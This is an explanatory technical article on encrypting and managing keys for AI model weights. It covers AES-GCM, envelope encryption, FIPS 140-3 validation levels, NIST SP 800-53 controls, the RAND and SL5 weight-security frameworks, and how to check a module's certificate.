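# FIPS 140-3 validated encryption and key management for AI model weights

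## Weights, keys and validated cryptography

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware, software or firmware that performs encryption and holds keys inside a defined boundary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that publishes the standard, runs a testing programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and a module that passes gets a numbered certificate. AI developers have a fairly narrow use for these modules, which is to protect the weights of their models. Much of the value of what developers own is in these few very large files, and anyone who copies them has the model.

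### The weights and the example model

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers an AI model learns during training. The trained model computes each answer by running its input through long chains of multiplications and additions with those numbers. The running example is a model with 1 trillion weights at 2 bytes each, or 2 TB in total. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Checkpoints saved during training usually include extra working data and can be several times larger, but the 2 TB here covers only the weights. The developer stores this checkpoint at one site, copies it to a second, and serves the model to users on GPUs, the processors that do most AI arithmetic.

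A copy of a model's weights works exactly as well as the original, because the weights are just numbers. A thief also needs a description of the model's architecture, software to run it and enough GPUs, but these cost far less than the training run. The owner may not notice the theft, since the original files are still in place, and has no way to recall a copy once it is out. The files' size offers limited protection, because a pocket-sized drive can hold 2 TB and a network link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that much in about 27 minutes.

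Model weights need protection in three states: at rest on a disk, in transit across a network or on a drive carried between sites, and in use when a GPU is computing with them. Encryption works well for the first two. Protecting weights in use is harder because methods for computing directly on encrypted data are far too slow for a model of this size, so the weights have to stay decrypted in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The main protection there is confidential computing, which uses hardware isolation to keep a machine's owner and its host software from reading a workload's memory.

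### AES and authenticated encryption

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a symmetric cipher, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts. It uses a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits to turn each 16-byte block of data into 16 bytes that look random to anyone without the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is far too many to guess. In practice, attackers target the place where the key is stored, the random numbers that produced it, or a person allowed to use it.

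The 2 TB checkpoint contains 125 billion such blocks, and software needs a rule for applying AES to all of them. In counter mode the rule is

$$C_i = P_i \oplus E_K(N \,\|\, i)$$

where *Pᵢ* is the *i*-th block of weights, *K* the key, *N* a nonce (a number that must never repeat under the same key) and *i* a counter. AES encrypts the nonce and counter together, and the software combines the result with the weights bit by bit, using the exclusive-or operation ⊕. Decryption is the same operation again.

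Counter mode hides the weights but doesn't stop anyone from changing them. Flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit in the decrypted file. In bfloat16, a common 2-byte number format, each weight has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Without learning the key, an attacker can turn a weight of 0.5 into 2¹²⁷, roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, by flipping its top exponent bit. Flipping the sign bit negates any weight.

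Authenticated encryption closes this gap. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), the most common form, encrypts as above and also computes a tag of up to 128 bits from the ciphertext and the key. The receiver recomputes the tag before accepting the data, and the tags won't match if even one bit has changed. The tag can also cover unencrypted information, such as a file name or a piece's position within the checkpoint, so that nobody can swap pieces undetected. GCM becomes insecure if the sender reuses a nonce with the same key. An attacker can then learn the exclusive-or of the two messages and gain information that helps in forging tags.

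### Agreeing on a key at a distance

Both sites in the example need the same AES key, and sending it in the clear would defeat the purpose. Public-key key establishment solves this. In the Diffie–Hellman method, two machines agree openly on a large prime *p* and a number *g*. The first picks a secret *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p*; the second picks a secret *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*. Each raises the number it received to its own secret power, and both arrive at the same value:

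$$(g^b)^a \equiv (g^a)^b \equiv g^{ab} \pmod p$$

They derive an AES key from that value. An eavesdropper sees both public numbers, but no known method on ordinary computers recovers *a* or *b* in feasible time if *p* is large enough. Most current systems do the same with points on an elliptic curve, which allows shorter keys. Each side must also verify the other's identity, normally with digital signatures. Otherwise an attacker in the middle could run a separate exchange with each site and read everything that passes between them.

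A large quantum computer would break this kind of key establishment, though not AES with a 256-bit key. NIST's replacement is ML-KEM, in which one side uses the other's public key to send it a random secret in protected form. Tested implementations are still scarce. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 certificate records in December 2026, and 22 of them covered ML-KEM.

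### Envelope encryption

Encrypting the checkpoint turns the problem of guarding 2 TB into the problem of guarding 32 bytes, the length of a 256-bit key. Envelope encryption is the usual way to handle those 32 bytes. It uses two keys: a data key, which encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, which encrypts the data key. The wrapping key normally stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. For the example checkpoint the steps are these:

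1. A cryptographic module on the storage server generates a random 256-bit data key.
2. The module encrypts the checkpoint with the data key, piece by piece, using AES-GCM.
3. The server sends the data key to the HSM over a protected channel. The HSM encrypts it under the wrapping key and returns the result. With NIST's AES Key Wrap method, the 32-byte key comes back as 40 bytes.
4. The server stores those 40 bytes beside the encrypted checkpoint and erases its plain copy of the data key.

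To load the model, a server sends the 40-byte wrapped key back to the HSM. The HSM checks that the server is allowed to have the key, unwraps it and returns the unwrapped key.

This arrangement suits large files because the HSM handles only the data key. HSMs are good at many small operations but would be a bottleneck for terabytes of data. To replace the wrapping key, the developer rewraps the 32-byte data key and leaves the 2 TB checkpoint unchanged. For the second site, the developer wraps the same data key under that site's wrapping key and can send the encrypted checkpoint as it is. If the developer destroys every copy of the data key, wrapped or not, every encrypted copy of the checkpoint becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups.

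Envelope encryption does not protect the weights from someone who misuses valid credentials. An administrator whose account has permission to unwrap the data key in the HSM can get the weights without breaking the encryption. Security therefore depends heavily on key custody, the arrangement that determines which people and organisations can use, copy, recover or destroy a key.

### What FIPS 140-3 covers

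All of the above assumes that the software and hardware do the cryptography correctly. FIPS 140-3 addresses that assumption. The standard, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), has a body of only three pages. Its 1994 and 2001 predecessors contained the requirements themselves, but FIPS 140-3 adopts two international standards, ISO/IEC 19790:2012 for the requirements and ISO/IEC 24759:2017 for the tests. NIST changes particular annexes through its SP 800-140 series. For example, SP 800-140C lists the approved algorithms, and SP 800-140D lists the approved ways to generate and establish keys.

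Readers therefore have to buy the requirements from ISO, although NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards* offers a limited number of free copies on request. The edition NIST uses can also differ from ISO's current one. According to the encyclopaedia entry *ISO/IEC 19790*, ISO replaced the 2012 edition in 2025, but NIST's list of governing documents, last updated in November 2025, still had the older one.

Testing applies to a module, and the vendor must define its boundary. Thales TCT's *FIPS 140 Certifications* lists chips, plug-in cards, security appliances and software libraries as examples, and notes that a server doing cryptography may contain an internal card that is the validated module. In that case, the rest of the server is outside the boundary. Likewise, a certificate for an encryption library does not cover the program that uses it to load checkpoints.

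The requirements within the boundary fall into eleven areas. Three cover the module's specification, its interfaces, and its roles, services and authentication. Software and firmware security and the operating environment cover the integrity of the code and the system it runs on. Physical security covers attackers who open the device, and non-invasive security covers those who measure it from outside, for example by recording its power use while it handles a key. NIST names the non-invasive requirements as the major change from FIPS 140-2.

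The management of sensitive security parameters is probably the area that matters most for weights. These parameters are the standard's term for keys and other values on which the module's security depends, and the area covers them from generation through storage to erasure. Under the self-test area, the module must check its own algorithms and stop if a check fails. Life-cycle assurance concerns how the vendor designs, builds and delivers the module, and the last area covers any defences the vendor claims against other attacks.

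### The four security levels

A module meets the requirements at one of four security levels, each stricter than the one below. NIST has the buyer choose the level to suit the application and its surroundings, which may range from a guarded facility to a completely unprotected location.

- Level 1 requires approved algorithms and production-grade components but no special physical protection. Most software modules are here. An example is the cryptographic interface in the kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, which atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, a testing laboratory's list of certificates, shows at Level 1 with certificate 5445 of July 2026.
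- Level 2 adds tamper evidence, such as seals that show if somebody has opened the device, and role-based authentication, in which an operator proves that he or she may act as, say, an administrator. The encryption vendor WinMagic (2026) describes Level 2 of the older FIPS 140-2 in the same terms. Qualcomm's Crypto Engine Core, a hardware module, has a Level 2 certificate of November 2023 in atsec's *FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 Certificates*. A Qualcomm module of the same name received a Level 1 certificate in August 2026, so a product name alone does not settle the level.
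- Level 3 calls for stronger physical protection and for authentication of the individual operator, as the HSM maker Crypto4A (2026) summarises it. A typical device detects that its cover has opened and erases its keys. Many HSMs are at this level, among them the Luna T-Series, whose FIPS 140-3 certificate, number 5450, ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* covers. So are some quite ordinary objects: FutureFive New Zealand's *Kingston gains FIPS 140-3 Level 3 for IronKey USBs* (2026) describes a USB drive with a keypad that holds up to 512 GB, a quarter of the example checkpoint.
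- Level 4 is for devices that must resist an attacker who has them in hand with no guard nearby. They surround the module with tamper detection and also protect it against abnormal temperatures and voltages, which attackers use to provoke errors. NIST's *Certificate #4558* is for one such device, the IBM 4770-001, an HSM on a plug-in card.

The IBM certificate is under FIPS 140-2, and its end date was 21 September 2026. Ivezic (2026), in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*, gives that as the day FIPS 140-2 certificates move to the historical list and no longer support new federal purchases. Level 4 replacements are slow to arrive. Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification* mentions another HSM, announced in October 2025, that the company designed for Level 4 physical protection but had not yet had certified.

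One system can use modules validated at different levels. In the example, a Level 1 software module in a guarded data centre might encrypt the 2 TB while a Level 3 HSM holds the wrapping key.

### Who does the testing

A vendor first hires an independent laboratory, which must be accredited by a separate NIST programme. Algorithm testing comes under the Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP). The implementation receives test inputs, and the CAVP compares its outputs with the expected answers. This catches an AES routine that produces incorrect outputs, but it tests little of how the module handles its keys. NIST warned as early as the FIPS 140-2 era that algorithm certificates alone do not satisfy the standard.

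The laboratory then tests the whole module, using the method explained in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025). ISO/IEC 24759 breaks the requirements into assertions, which are statements that must be true of the module at a given level. For each assertion, it lists the documents the vendor must supply and the steps the tester must carry out. The laboratory sends its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), the joint US and Canadian body that reviews it, sends back questions and issues the certificate. Because the vendor pays the laboratory, the main checks on a lenient report are the CMVP's review and its part in accrediting laboratories.

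A validated module is a specific version that has been through all this. NIST uses "compliant" to mean only that the vendor believes its product meets the requirements. Even with validation, NIST gives no assurance that a product uses its embedded module correctly, and according to the standard, conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". In 2017, for example, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found that a widely used Infineon chip library generated RSA keys (another kind of public key) that attackers could break. Some of the affected devices held FIPS 140-2 certificates.

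### Who has to use validated modules

Under the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), the standard binds US federal agencies and covers modules that others operate for them under contract. Agencies may instead use modules approved for classified information. Otherwise, if an agency decides that some information needs cryptographic protection, it must use a validated module. NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as "unprotected plaintext".

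Agencies must treat data encrypted with unvalidated cryptography as plaintext, even though a correct but unvalidated AES-GCM library produces exactly the same bytes as a validated one when given the same key, nonce and input. The rule exists because an agency cannot tell from ciphertext whether the key was any good. Between 2006 and 2008, Debian's version of the OpenSSL library drew its keys from such a small pool of random values that an attacker could try them all, yet its output looked normal. Before the CMVP existed, NIST recounts, each government office had to judge encryption products for itself, with no standard requirements. Treating everything untested as plaintext spares agencies that work and avoids arguments with vendors, but agencies must sometimes disregard good cryptography while it waits for a certificate.

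A private AI developer has no such duty under FIPS 140-3. Private organisations can adopt the standard voluntarily, and a contract can make it compulsory. Defence contractors are the clearest example. Allison, in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, describes how the Defense Department's contract and certification rules make an outdated certificate a problem at audit. A developer that runs a model for an agency may be in a similar position. Even then, a contract clause that protects the agency's information would cover prompts and documents but might not cover the developer's own weights.

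When no contract requires validated modules, using them is optional but reasonable for most of the path that the weights take. The developer gets independent testing that it would struggle to reproduce, and a certificate that customers and auditors already know how to check. In return, it pays more and has fewer products to choose from, often older ones. Where no validated module exists yet, as with a newly released GPU, a private developer, unlike an agency, can turn on the hardware's own encryption and count it as real, if less certain, protection.

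## What NIST SP 800-53 requires

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security requirements for federal computer systems. Many private organisations also use it. While FIPS 140-3 governs how a cryptographic module has to work, SP 800-53 covers the system around it, including which data to encrypt, how to handle the keys and how to move storage media between buildings.

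The catalogue groups its controls into 20 families. SC-28, for example, is control 28 of the System and Communications Protection family, and SC-28(1) is its first enhancement, an addition that makes it stricter or more specific. A companion document, SP 800-53B, lists the baseline controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. A system is low-impact if a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do limited harm, moderate-impact if the harm would be serious, and high-impact if it would be severe or catastrophic. High seems the natural choice for a frontier model, because the developer can't get the weights back from whoever has copied them.

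The current release, 5.2.0, dates from 27 August 2025. It deals with software updates and patches (NIST, 2025), and NIST's list of changes includes none of the controls on encryption, keys or media. The baselines are also unchanged.

### What the baselines include

The table covers the controls that bear most directly on the 2 TB checkpoint, its keys and its copies.

| Control | Duty for the example checkpoint | Moderate | High |
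|---|---|---|---|
| SC-13 Cryptographic protection | List each use of cryptography and implement the type that each use needs | Yes | Yes |
| SC-12 Key establishment and management | Create, distribute, store, give access to and destroy keys under written rules | Yes | Yes |
| SC-12(1) Availability | Keep the weights available if a user loses a key | No | Yes |
| SC-12(2) Symmetric keys | Manage AES keys with FIPS-validated or NSA-approved technology | No | No |
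| SC-12(3) Asymmetric keys | Manage public-key pairs by one of the listed routes | No | No |
| SC-12(6) Physical control of keys | Keep physical hold of the keys when an outside provider encrypts the stored weights | No | No |
| SC-28 Information at rest | Protect the confidentiality or integrity of stored weights, or both | Yes | Yes |
| SC-28(1) Cryptographic protection | Use cryptography against both disclosure and modification of stored weights | Yes | Yes |
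| SC-28(2) Offline storage | Move chosen copies off the network | No | No |
| SC-28(3) Cryptographic keys | Store keys under protection, such as in hardware | No | No |
| SC-8 Transmission | Protect the confidentiality or integrity of weights on a network, or both | Yes | Yes |
| SC-8(1) Cryptographic protection | Use cryptography to do so | Yes | Yes |
| MP-4 Media storage | Lock up and account for drives and tapes | Yes | Yes |
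| MP-5 Media transport | Protect and track drives outside controlled areas | Yes | Yes |
| MP-7 Media use | Restrict or prohibit types of media on chosen systems | Yes | Yes |
| CP-9(8) Cryptographic protection of backups | Use cryptography against disclosure and modification of backup copies | Yes | Yes |
| IA-7 Authentication to modules | Authenticate the people who operate the cryptographic module | Yes | Yes |
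| SC-39 Process isolation | Give each running process its own execution domain | Yes | Yes |
| SC-39(1) Hardware separation | Use hardware to keep the processes apart | No | No |

Among these controls, the high baseline adds only SC-12(1) to the moderate baseline, which guards against losing the weights but not against theft. The high baseline is stricter mainly in other areas, such as tamper protection and the isolation of system components. The low baseline does not generally require encrypting stored or transmitted data. It includes SC-13, which UpGuard's *SC-13* lists for all three levels, but this control only concerns the kind of cryptography to use.

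Several of the enhancements that would help most to protect weights are not in any baseline. A developer has to choose to add SC-28(3) if it wants its keys in hardware, or SC-12(6) if it wants physical control of them when a cloud provider stores the checkpoint. AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve actions the developer selects, is also not in any baseline. It would suit the export of a data key because it is one of the few defences against an administrator with valid credentials.

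### The blanks

Many controls contain blanks that the organisation must fill. NIST calls a blank an "assignment" if the organisation writes its own value and a "selection" if it picks from a list. For example, SC-28(1) has one blank for the information that needs cryptographic protection and another for the components or media that store it.

The assessor then checks the system against what the organisation wrote. If a developer enters "customer personal data" as the information to protect, it can comply fully with SC-28(1) while its 2 TB checkpoint is stored unencrypted on the same disks. The developer therefore needs to name the weights and every place that holds them. In the example, those places are the main store, the second site and the GPU servers' own drives, which hold cached copies. The list should also include derived versions, because rounding each weight to one byte produces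 a 1 TB file that is often nearly as useful to a thief as the original.

Selections can weaken a control in the same way. SC-8 and SC-8(1) let the organisation choose confidentiality, integrity or both. A developer that chose only integrity could send the weights across a network unencrypted, with a tag to detect changes, and still meet the control. SC-28(1) does not offer that choice because it covers both disclosure and modification.

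### Stored weights and backups

SC-28 alone does not require encryption. NIST mentions file-share scanning and write-once storage as other possible mechanisms, and secure offline storage where online protection is inadequate. The enhancement SC-28(1) requires cryptography, and both the moderate and high baselines include it.

SC-28(1) covers modification, which affects the choice of cipher mode. Plain counter mode isn't enough because it doesn't detect changes, so AES-GCM fits much better. Full-disk encryption usually uses XTS mode, which has no authentication tag, so a strict assessor could ask what else protects the integrity of the weights.

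An organisation can satisfy SC-28(1) by encrypting either whole media or individual files, but the two methods stop different attackers. Disk encryption protects a drive removed from a server, but while the server is running, it decrypts data for any account with permission to read the disk. File encryption with a separately held data key also stops an intruder who has such an account but no access to the key.

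CP-9(8) extends cryptographic protection to backups, with a blank for the backup information it covers. A separate requirement is useful because backup software often reads files through the server's disk encryption and writes them elsewhere unencrypted. The second site in the example may also count as an alternate storage site under another control, CP-6, in which case its protections must be equivalent to those at the primary site.

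SC-28(2) would require moving chosen information off the network. This is impractical for the copy that GPUs load every day but suits a reserve copy or an old model that nobody is using. An attacker on the network cannot reach a file stored this way, even with stolen credentials.

### Keys

SC-12 requires written rules for the generation, distribution, storage, access and destruction of keys. In the example, the rules would specify the module that generates the data key, how the wrapped key reaches the second site, the HSMs that hold the wrapping keys, the servers and people that may request an unwrap, and the event that triggers destruction. The control sets no minimum content for these rules, so a developer could simply write "vendor defaults", which would give an assessor little to check.

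SC-12(1), on availability, covers the risk that a developer loses its keys and can't decrypt its own weights. NIST calls escrow, the deposit of a spare key with a trusted holder, a common practice for preventing this. Escrow helps if an HSM fails, but every spare copy is another key that could be stolen. SC-12(1) doesn't limit the number of copies or who can hold them, so the developer has to set those limits under SC-12 itself.

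SC-12(2) requires the organisation to produce, control and distribute symmetric keys using either FIPS-validated or NSA-approved technology. It would apply to the data key and the wrapping keys. SC-12(3) covers public-key pairs, such as those the two sites use to authenticate each other. Its options include NSA-approved technology, keying material put in place beforehand, certificates from the Department of Defense, and certificates issued under the organisation's own requirements. A private developer will usually have to use its own certificates, so the quality of this control depends on how well the developer runs its certificate authority.

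SC-12(6) matters if the second site belongs to a cloud provider. The developer could keep the HSM in its own building and give the provider only ciphertext, which works well for a backup. If the site also serves the model, its machines need the data key whenever they load the weights. The developer can still refuse later requests for the key because it physically controls the HSM, but this does not prevent the provider from copying the key or the weights from memory while it has them.

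SC-28(3) covers key storage and lets the organisation choose between a hardware-protected key store and safeguards it defines itself. NIST's example of such hardware is a Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip found in most servers. An HSM would also qualify. The hardware option is better for the wrapping key, because "organisation-defined safeguards" could mean a password-protected file.

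IA-7 requires authentication to the cryptographic module in line with applicable laws, policies and standards. It has no blank for the organization to fill in, but its requirements depend on which of those rules apply. A federal agency has to follow FIPS 140-3, whose authentication requirements rise with the security level. For a private developer with no federal obligations, IA-7 may require very little. The developer can set a stricter requirement by adopting FIPS 140-3 as internal policy and choosing Level 3 for the HSM, so that each unwrap or export is traceable to one person or machine.

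### Networks and removable media

SC-8 applies to both internal and external networks, so the checkpoint needs protection on the link between the two sites and on the way from the storage server to the GPU servers in the same building. Under SC-8 alone, the organisation can protect a cable physically, for example with a guarded and monitored conduit. SC-8(1) requires cryptography, and NIST's examples are TLS and IPsec, the standard protocols for encrypting network traffic.

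SC-8 is less clear about shorter connections, such as the internal bus that carries weights within a GPU server and the dedicated links that GPUs use to exchange data for a large model. Its discussion refers to networks and to components that can transmit information, such as servers and printers. An organisation could reasonably read that either way, so it should document whether it treats these connections as transmission.

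Another enhancement, SC-8(2), requires protecting information while a system is preparing to send it and while a system is receiving it, including at points where one protocol changes to another. Many data centres decrypt TLS at a gateway and pass the data on internally, which would expose the weights at such a point. No baseline selects SC-8(2).

MP-4 requires organisations to physically control and securely store removable media until they destroy or sanitise it. A failed drive from a GPU server should stay under those controls, since much of the checkpoint may still be readable. If the drive held only ciphertext, the developer can sanitise it more easily by destroying the key, a technique NIST accepts under the name cryptographic erase.

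MP-5 requires the organisation to protect and account for drives outside controlled areas, document their movements and allow only authorised people to handle their transport. NIST gives cryptography and locked containers as examples of protection, so the control could be read as allowing an unencrypted checkpoint in a locked case. An earlier version of the catalogue covered encryption of media in transport in MP-5(4), which NIST has since withdrawn and incorporated into SC-28(1). The developer therefore has to list transport drives among the media in SC-28(1), or neither control may require their encryption. MP-5(3), which no baseline selects, adds an identified custodian for each journey.

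MP-7 governs which media people may connect to which systems, and prohibits portable storage devices without an identifiable owner. A sensible policy would prohibit removable storage on every machine that can read the weights, except for one transfer station that accepts only registered, encrypted drives. A stricter enhancement, MP-7(2), prohibits media that are hard to sanitise. NIST counts solid-state drives and USB media among these, so adopting the enhancement would rule out most of the drives people would use to carry a checkpoint.

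### Where FIPS validation comes in

SC-13 requires an organisation to determine its uses of cryptography and implement the types of cryptography it has specified for each use. These requirements do not name FIPS, which appears only in the control's discussion and in its reference to FIPS 140-3. The discussion gives FIPS-validated cryptography as one of two generally applicable standards, alongside NSA-approved cryptography. NIST withdrew a former enhancement, SC-13(1) "FIPS-validated cryptography", and incorporated it into the main control.

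SC-13 also doesn't require encryption. An older version of its discussion, which appears in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *SC-13 Cryptographic Protection*, said so explicitly. The current text omits that sentence, but the controls still work the same way. SC-28(1), SC-8(1) and CP-9(8) require cryptography, and SC-13 specifies what kind.

SC-13 lets an organization specify which cryptography it will use, but FISMA requires federal agencies to use FIPS-validated cryptography. An agency that entered "any AES library" could therefore comply with its own SC-13 entry and still violate FISMA. National security systems follow a separate instruction, CNSSI 1253, which specifies FIPS-validated cryptography for all components that support it, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026).

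Cloud services sold to agencies go through FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises them. FedRAMP fills the blank for types of cryptography with "FIPS-validated or NSA-approved". Its guidance, as reproduced by Cloudaware, a cloud management vendor, applies SC-13, at a minimum, to the cryptography in seven other controls and enhancements. Four of these bear on the example: CP-9(8), MP-5, SC-8(1) and SC-28(1). The guidance also makes the cloud provider responsible for checking that encryption is properly configured. It allows an unvalidated version of a module only when that version fixes a known vulnerability.

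SP 800-171 sets rules for contractors whose systems hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Requirement 3.13.11 of its second revision, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, tells them to "employ FIPS-validated cryptography" when they use cryptography to keep that information confidential. The third revision replaced those words with a blank like the one in SC-13.

Two enhancements in SP 800-53 name FIPS validation in their binding text. SC-12(2) covers symmetric keys. SA-4(7) covers purchasing and requires a FIPS-validated or NSA-approved module in certain commercial products that rely on cryptography. Neither enhancement is in any baseline, so a private developer can adopt the whole high baseline and pass an honest assessment without having any validated modules.

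### A weak and a strong entry for SC-13

Many security plans contain a weak entry like this: "Uses: protection of sensitive data at rest and in transit. Types: industry-standard encryption, AES-256 or better." The phrase "sensitive data" might not include weights. AES-256 is an algorithm, so any library that implements it would satisfy the entry, even if the library has not been tested. The entry also omits the protection of keys, so it would allow a data key to be stored in a configuration file beside the checkpoint.

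A strong entry goes use by use:

| Use | Type of cryptography |
|---|---|
| Checkpoints, cached copies and backups at both sites | AES-256-GCM in a module with an active FIPS 140-3 certificate, in the version and on the operating system that the certificate lists |
| Wrapping of data keys | AES-256 key wrap inside an HSM validated at FIPS 140-3 Level 3 |
| Links between sites, and between servers and HSMs | TLS 1.3 or IPsec, with validated modules at both ends |
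| Drives in transport | The same AES-256-GCM files, with no data key on the drive in plain form |
| Transfer of weights from server to GPU and between GPUs | The hardware's own encryption, in a validated module where one exists; otherwise a written exception with an owner and a review date |

An assessor can check nearly every row against a certificate, a configuration file or a signed exception. The GPU row is the most useful in practice, because a validated module is least likely to exist there and a blanket claim of "FIPS-validated everywhere" would be false from the start.

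The strong entry takes more upkeep. If a certificate moves to the historical list, or if the developer installs a patched version that the certificate doesn't cover, the system no longer matches its plan. The developer should decide in advance who may approve a temporary departure from the plan and for how long. Otherwise administrators will be tempted to delay a security patch to keep the paperwork correct, and the delay is usually a greater risk than the departure.

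### Weights during computation

No control in SP 800-53 requires encryption of data while a processor is computing with it. SC-28 covers only information at rest, which NIST describes as information that is "not in process or in transit". A developer could choose to add "weights in GPU memory" to the cryptographic uses it defines under SC-13.

The nearest baseline control is SC-39, process isolation, which requires a separate execution domain for each running process. Operating systems normally meet it by giving each process its own range of memory addresses, which keeps one ordinary program from reading another's memory. This does not protect against the operating system, which assigns the addresses, or against an administrator who controls that system. On a GPU server, such an administrator could read the decrypted weights out of the process serving the model.

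SC-39(1) adds hardware separation. NIST's example is hardware memory management, which practically every server processor has had for decades and which the operating system controls. Despite its name, SC-39(1) can therefore be met without anything close to confidential computing. SC-49, which covers hardware-enforced separation between security domains, could come closer if the organisation defined the host software and the model workload as different domains. Neither SC-39(1) nor SC-49 is in a baseline.

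SC-4 covers data left in shared resources. It is in the moderate and high baselines and would apply if a GPU passed from one customer to another with old weights still in its memory. It does not protect weights while the model is running.

SA-8(19), an enhancement on "continuous protection", has the broadest wording. Its design principle is that data should have no unprotected periods during creation, storage, processing or communication. But protection can mean access control, so an organisation could adopt the principle and still leave the weights unencrypted in HBM. No baseline includes it. A developer that wants confidential computing for its weights will have to write that requirement itself, perhaps as its interpretation of SC-39(1) or SC-49.

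### What AI-specific documents add

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), written by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, is probably the most influential document on this subject. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to stop, from amateurs at SL1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at SL5. It recommends encrypting weights in storage and transit, and using confidential computing to protect them in use.

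For the highest level, the RAND report also calls for new hardware that would hold the weights and offer only an interface for running the model, much as an HSM uses a key without revealing it. This would solve the problem that SP 800-53 does not, but the hardware would be far harder to build than an HSM. An HSM holds a few thousand bytes and does small calculations, while the equivalent for the example model would have to hold 2 TB and do all the arithmetic of a GPU cluster inside the protected boundary.

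The SL5 Standard takes its name and its attacker from RAND's top level. Thiergart and colleagues work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group with participants from AI companies, and their version 0.1 of March 2026 is a preliminary draft. It is an overlay, meaning a set of additions to SP 800-53 for a particular kind of system, and it fills in some of the blanks discussed above:

- For SC-8(1), it selects both confidentiality and integrity. It also settles the question of short connections by requiring encryption on the links between accelerators. For links between facilities, it requires encryption devices validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3.
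- For SC-28(3), it selects the hardware-protected key store. Each accelerator that handles protected weights must have a dedicated secure element for its keys, which the host system can't read.
- For SC-13, it specifies validation only for the encryption devices between facilities and leaves all other uses to existing frameworks and to the organisation's own policies.

The draft's choice for SC-28(3) improves on the baselines, which don't include that enhancement. The draft has no entry for SC-28(1), so a reader who wants to know how to encrypt a stored checkpoint must refer to the ordinary high baselines, most of whose controls the draft treats as necessary anyway. It covers SC-13 in less detail than SC-28(3) and sets no validation level for the accelerators' own encryption. The CNSSI 1253 rule it cites applies to components that support validated cryptography, and a new accelerator may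 not support it.

Thiergart and colleagues accept that sensitive data, including weights in use, must be unencrypted during computation. To protect it, they turn to tamper protection under SR-9, a supply-chain control in the high baseline. They extend this protection to the compute cores and accelerator memory, where an attacker with physical access might otherwise read the data, and mention erasing sensitive data as a possible response to tampering.

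NIST is preparing its own overlays. The project began with a concept paper in August 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), after an executive order told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, gives model weights as an example of the components to protect. Of the project's five proposed use cases, security controls for developers would matter most for model weights.

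NIST had hoped to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for another use case, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, but the project page still listed no complete draft overlay when NIST renamed the project. The overlays will be optional, but they can set values for the blanks, which a customer could then write into a contract.

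## Choosing a validated module and checking its certificate

The strong SC-13 entry calls for a module with an active certificate, in the version and on the operating system that the certificate lists. The records for checking this are public and free. Most of the work is finding out which module each machine uses.

### The procedure

1. List every place where hardware or software encrypts or decrypts the weights or their keys. In the example these include the storage server, the HSMs, both ends of the link between the sites, the backup system, the transfer station that writes portable drives, and the GPU servers. Any gateway that decrypts network traffic and passes it on belongs on the list too.
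2. Name the module that does the work at each place. A product name is not enough, because the product may contain several modules.
3. Find the module's certificate in NIST's online database. If the module is a component from another supplier, the certificate may carry that supplier's name.
4. Match the exact version, the hardware and the tested operational environment, meaning the combination of operating system, machine and processor on which the laboratory ran its tests.
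5. Read the security policy, a public document that the vendor writes and NIST links from the certificate. It lists the permitted algorithms and the settings for the module's approved mode, the only mode that the validation covers.
6. Check the certificate's status and end date, and write down the day of the check.

The second step can be hard. Hurst points out that one program can contain several built-in copies of the OpenSSL encryption library, which different components use for network links, signatures and storage. Updating the copy that came with the operating system changes none of them. Unless the developer can rebuild the program, only its manufacturer can tell which copy encrypts the weights.

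NIST's *Validated Modules* advises buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter confirming that its product is or contains a validated module, giving the certificate number, and confirming that this module provides all the product's cryptographic services. The last confirmation matters most, because a vendor can truthfully claim to include a validated module that never touches the customer's files. If the letter and the certificate disagree, NIST says the vendor isn't offering a validated solution.

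### A real certificate

OpenSSL is a free library that most Linux systems include. Since version 3.0 it has kept its FIPS code in a separate file, the FIPS provider, which programs can load when they need validated cryptography. OpenSSL (2025) announced in March 2025 that version 3.1.2 had passed FIPS 140-3 validation.

NIST's *Certificate #4985* (2025) shows the provider as active at Level 1, with an end date of 10 March 2030. The approved algorithms include AES-GCM for the checkpoint, AES Key Wrap for data keys, and the TLS 1.3 key derivation function. They don't include post-quantum algorithms such as ML-KEM. For those, a developer would need the provider's newer version, 3.5.9, which according to Hurst received certificate 5586 in November 2026.

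The certificate also has a caveat: "No assurance of the minimum strength of generated SSPs (e.g., keys)." SSPs are sensitive security parameters. OpenSSL's *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2023) explains that the provider generates keys from random input supplied by the calling program, which is responsible for using a suitable source with at least 256 bits of security strength. The validation covers how the provider processes the input but not the source. A weak source could make the data keys guessable even though the certificate is valid, so the developer needs separate evidence that the source is strong enough.

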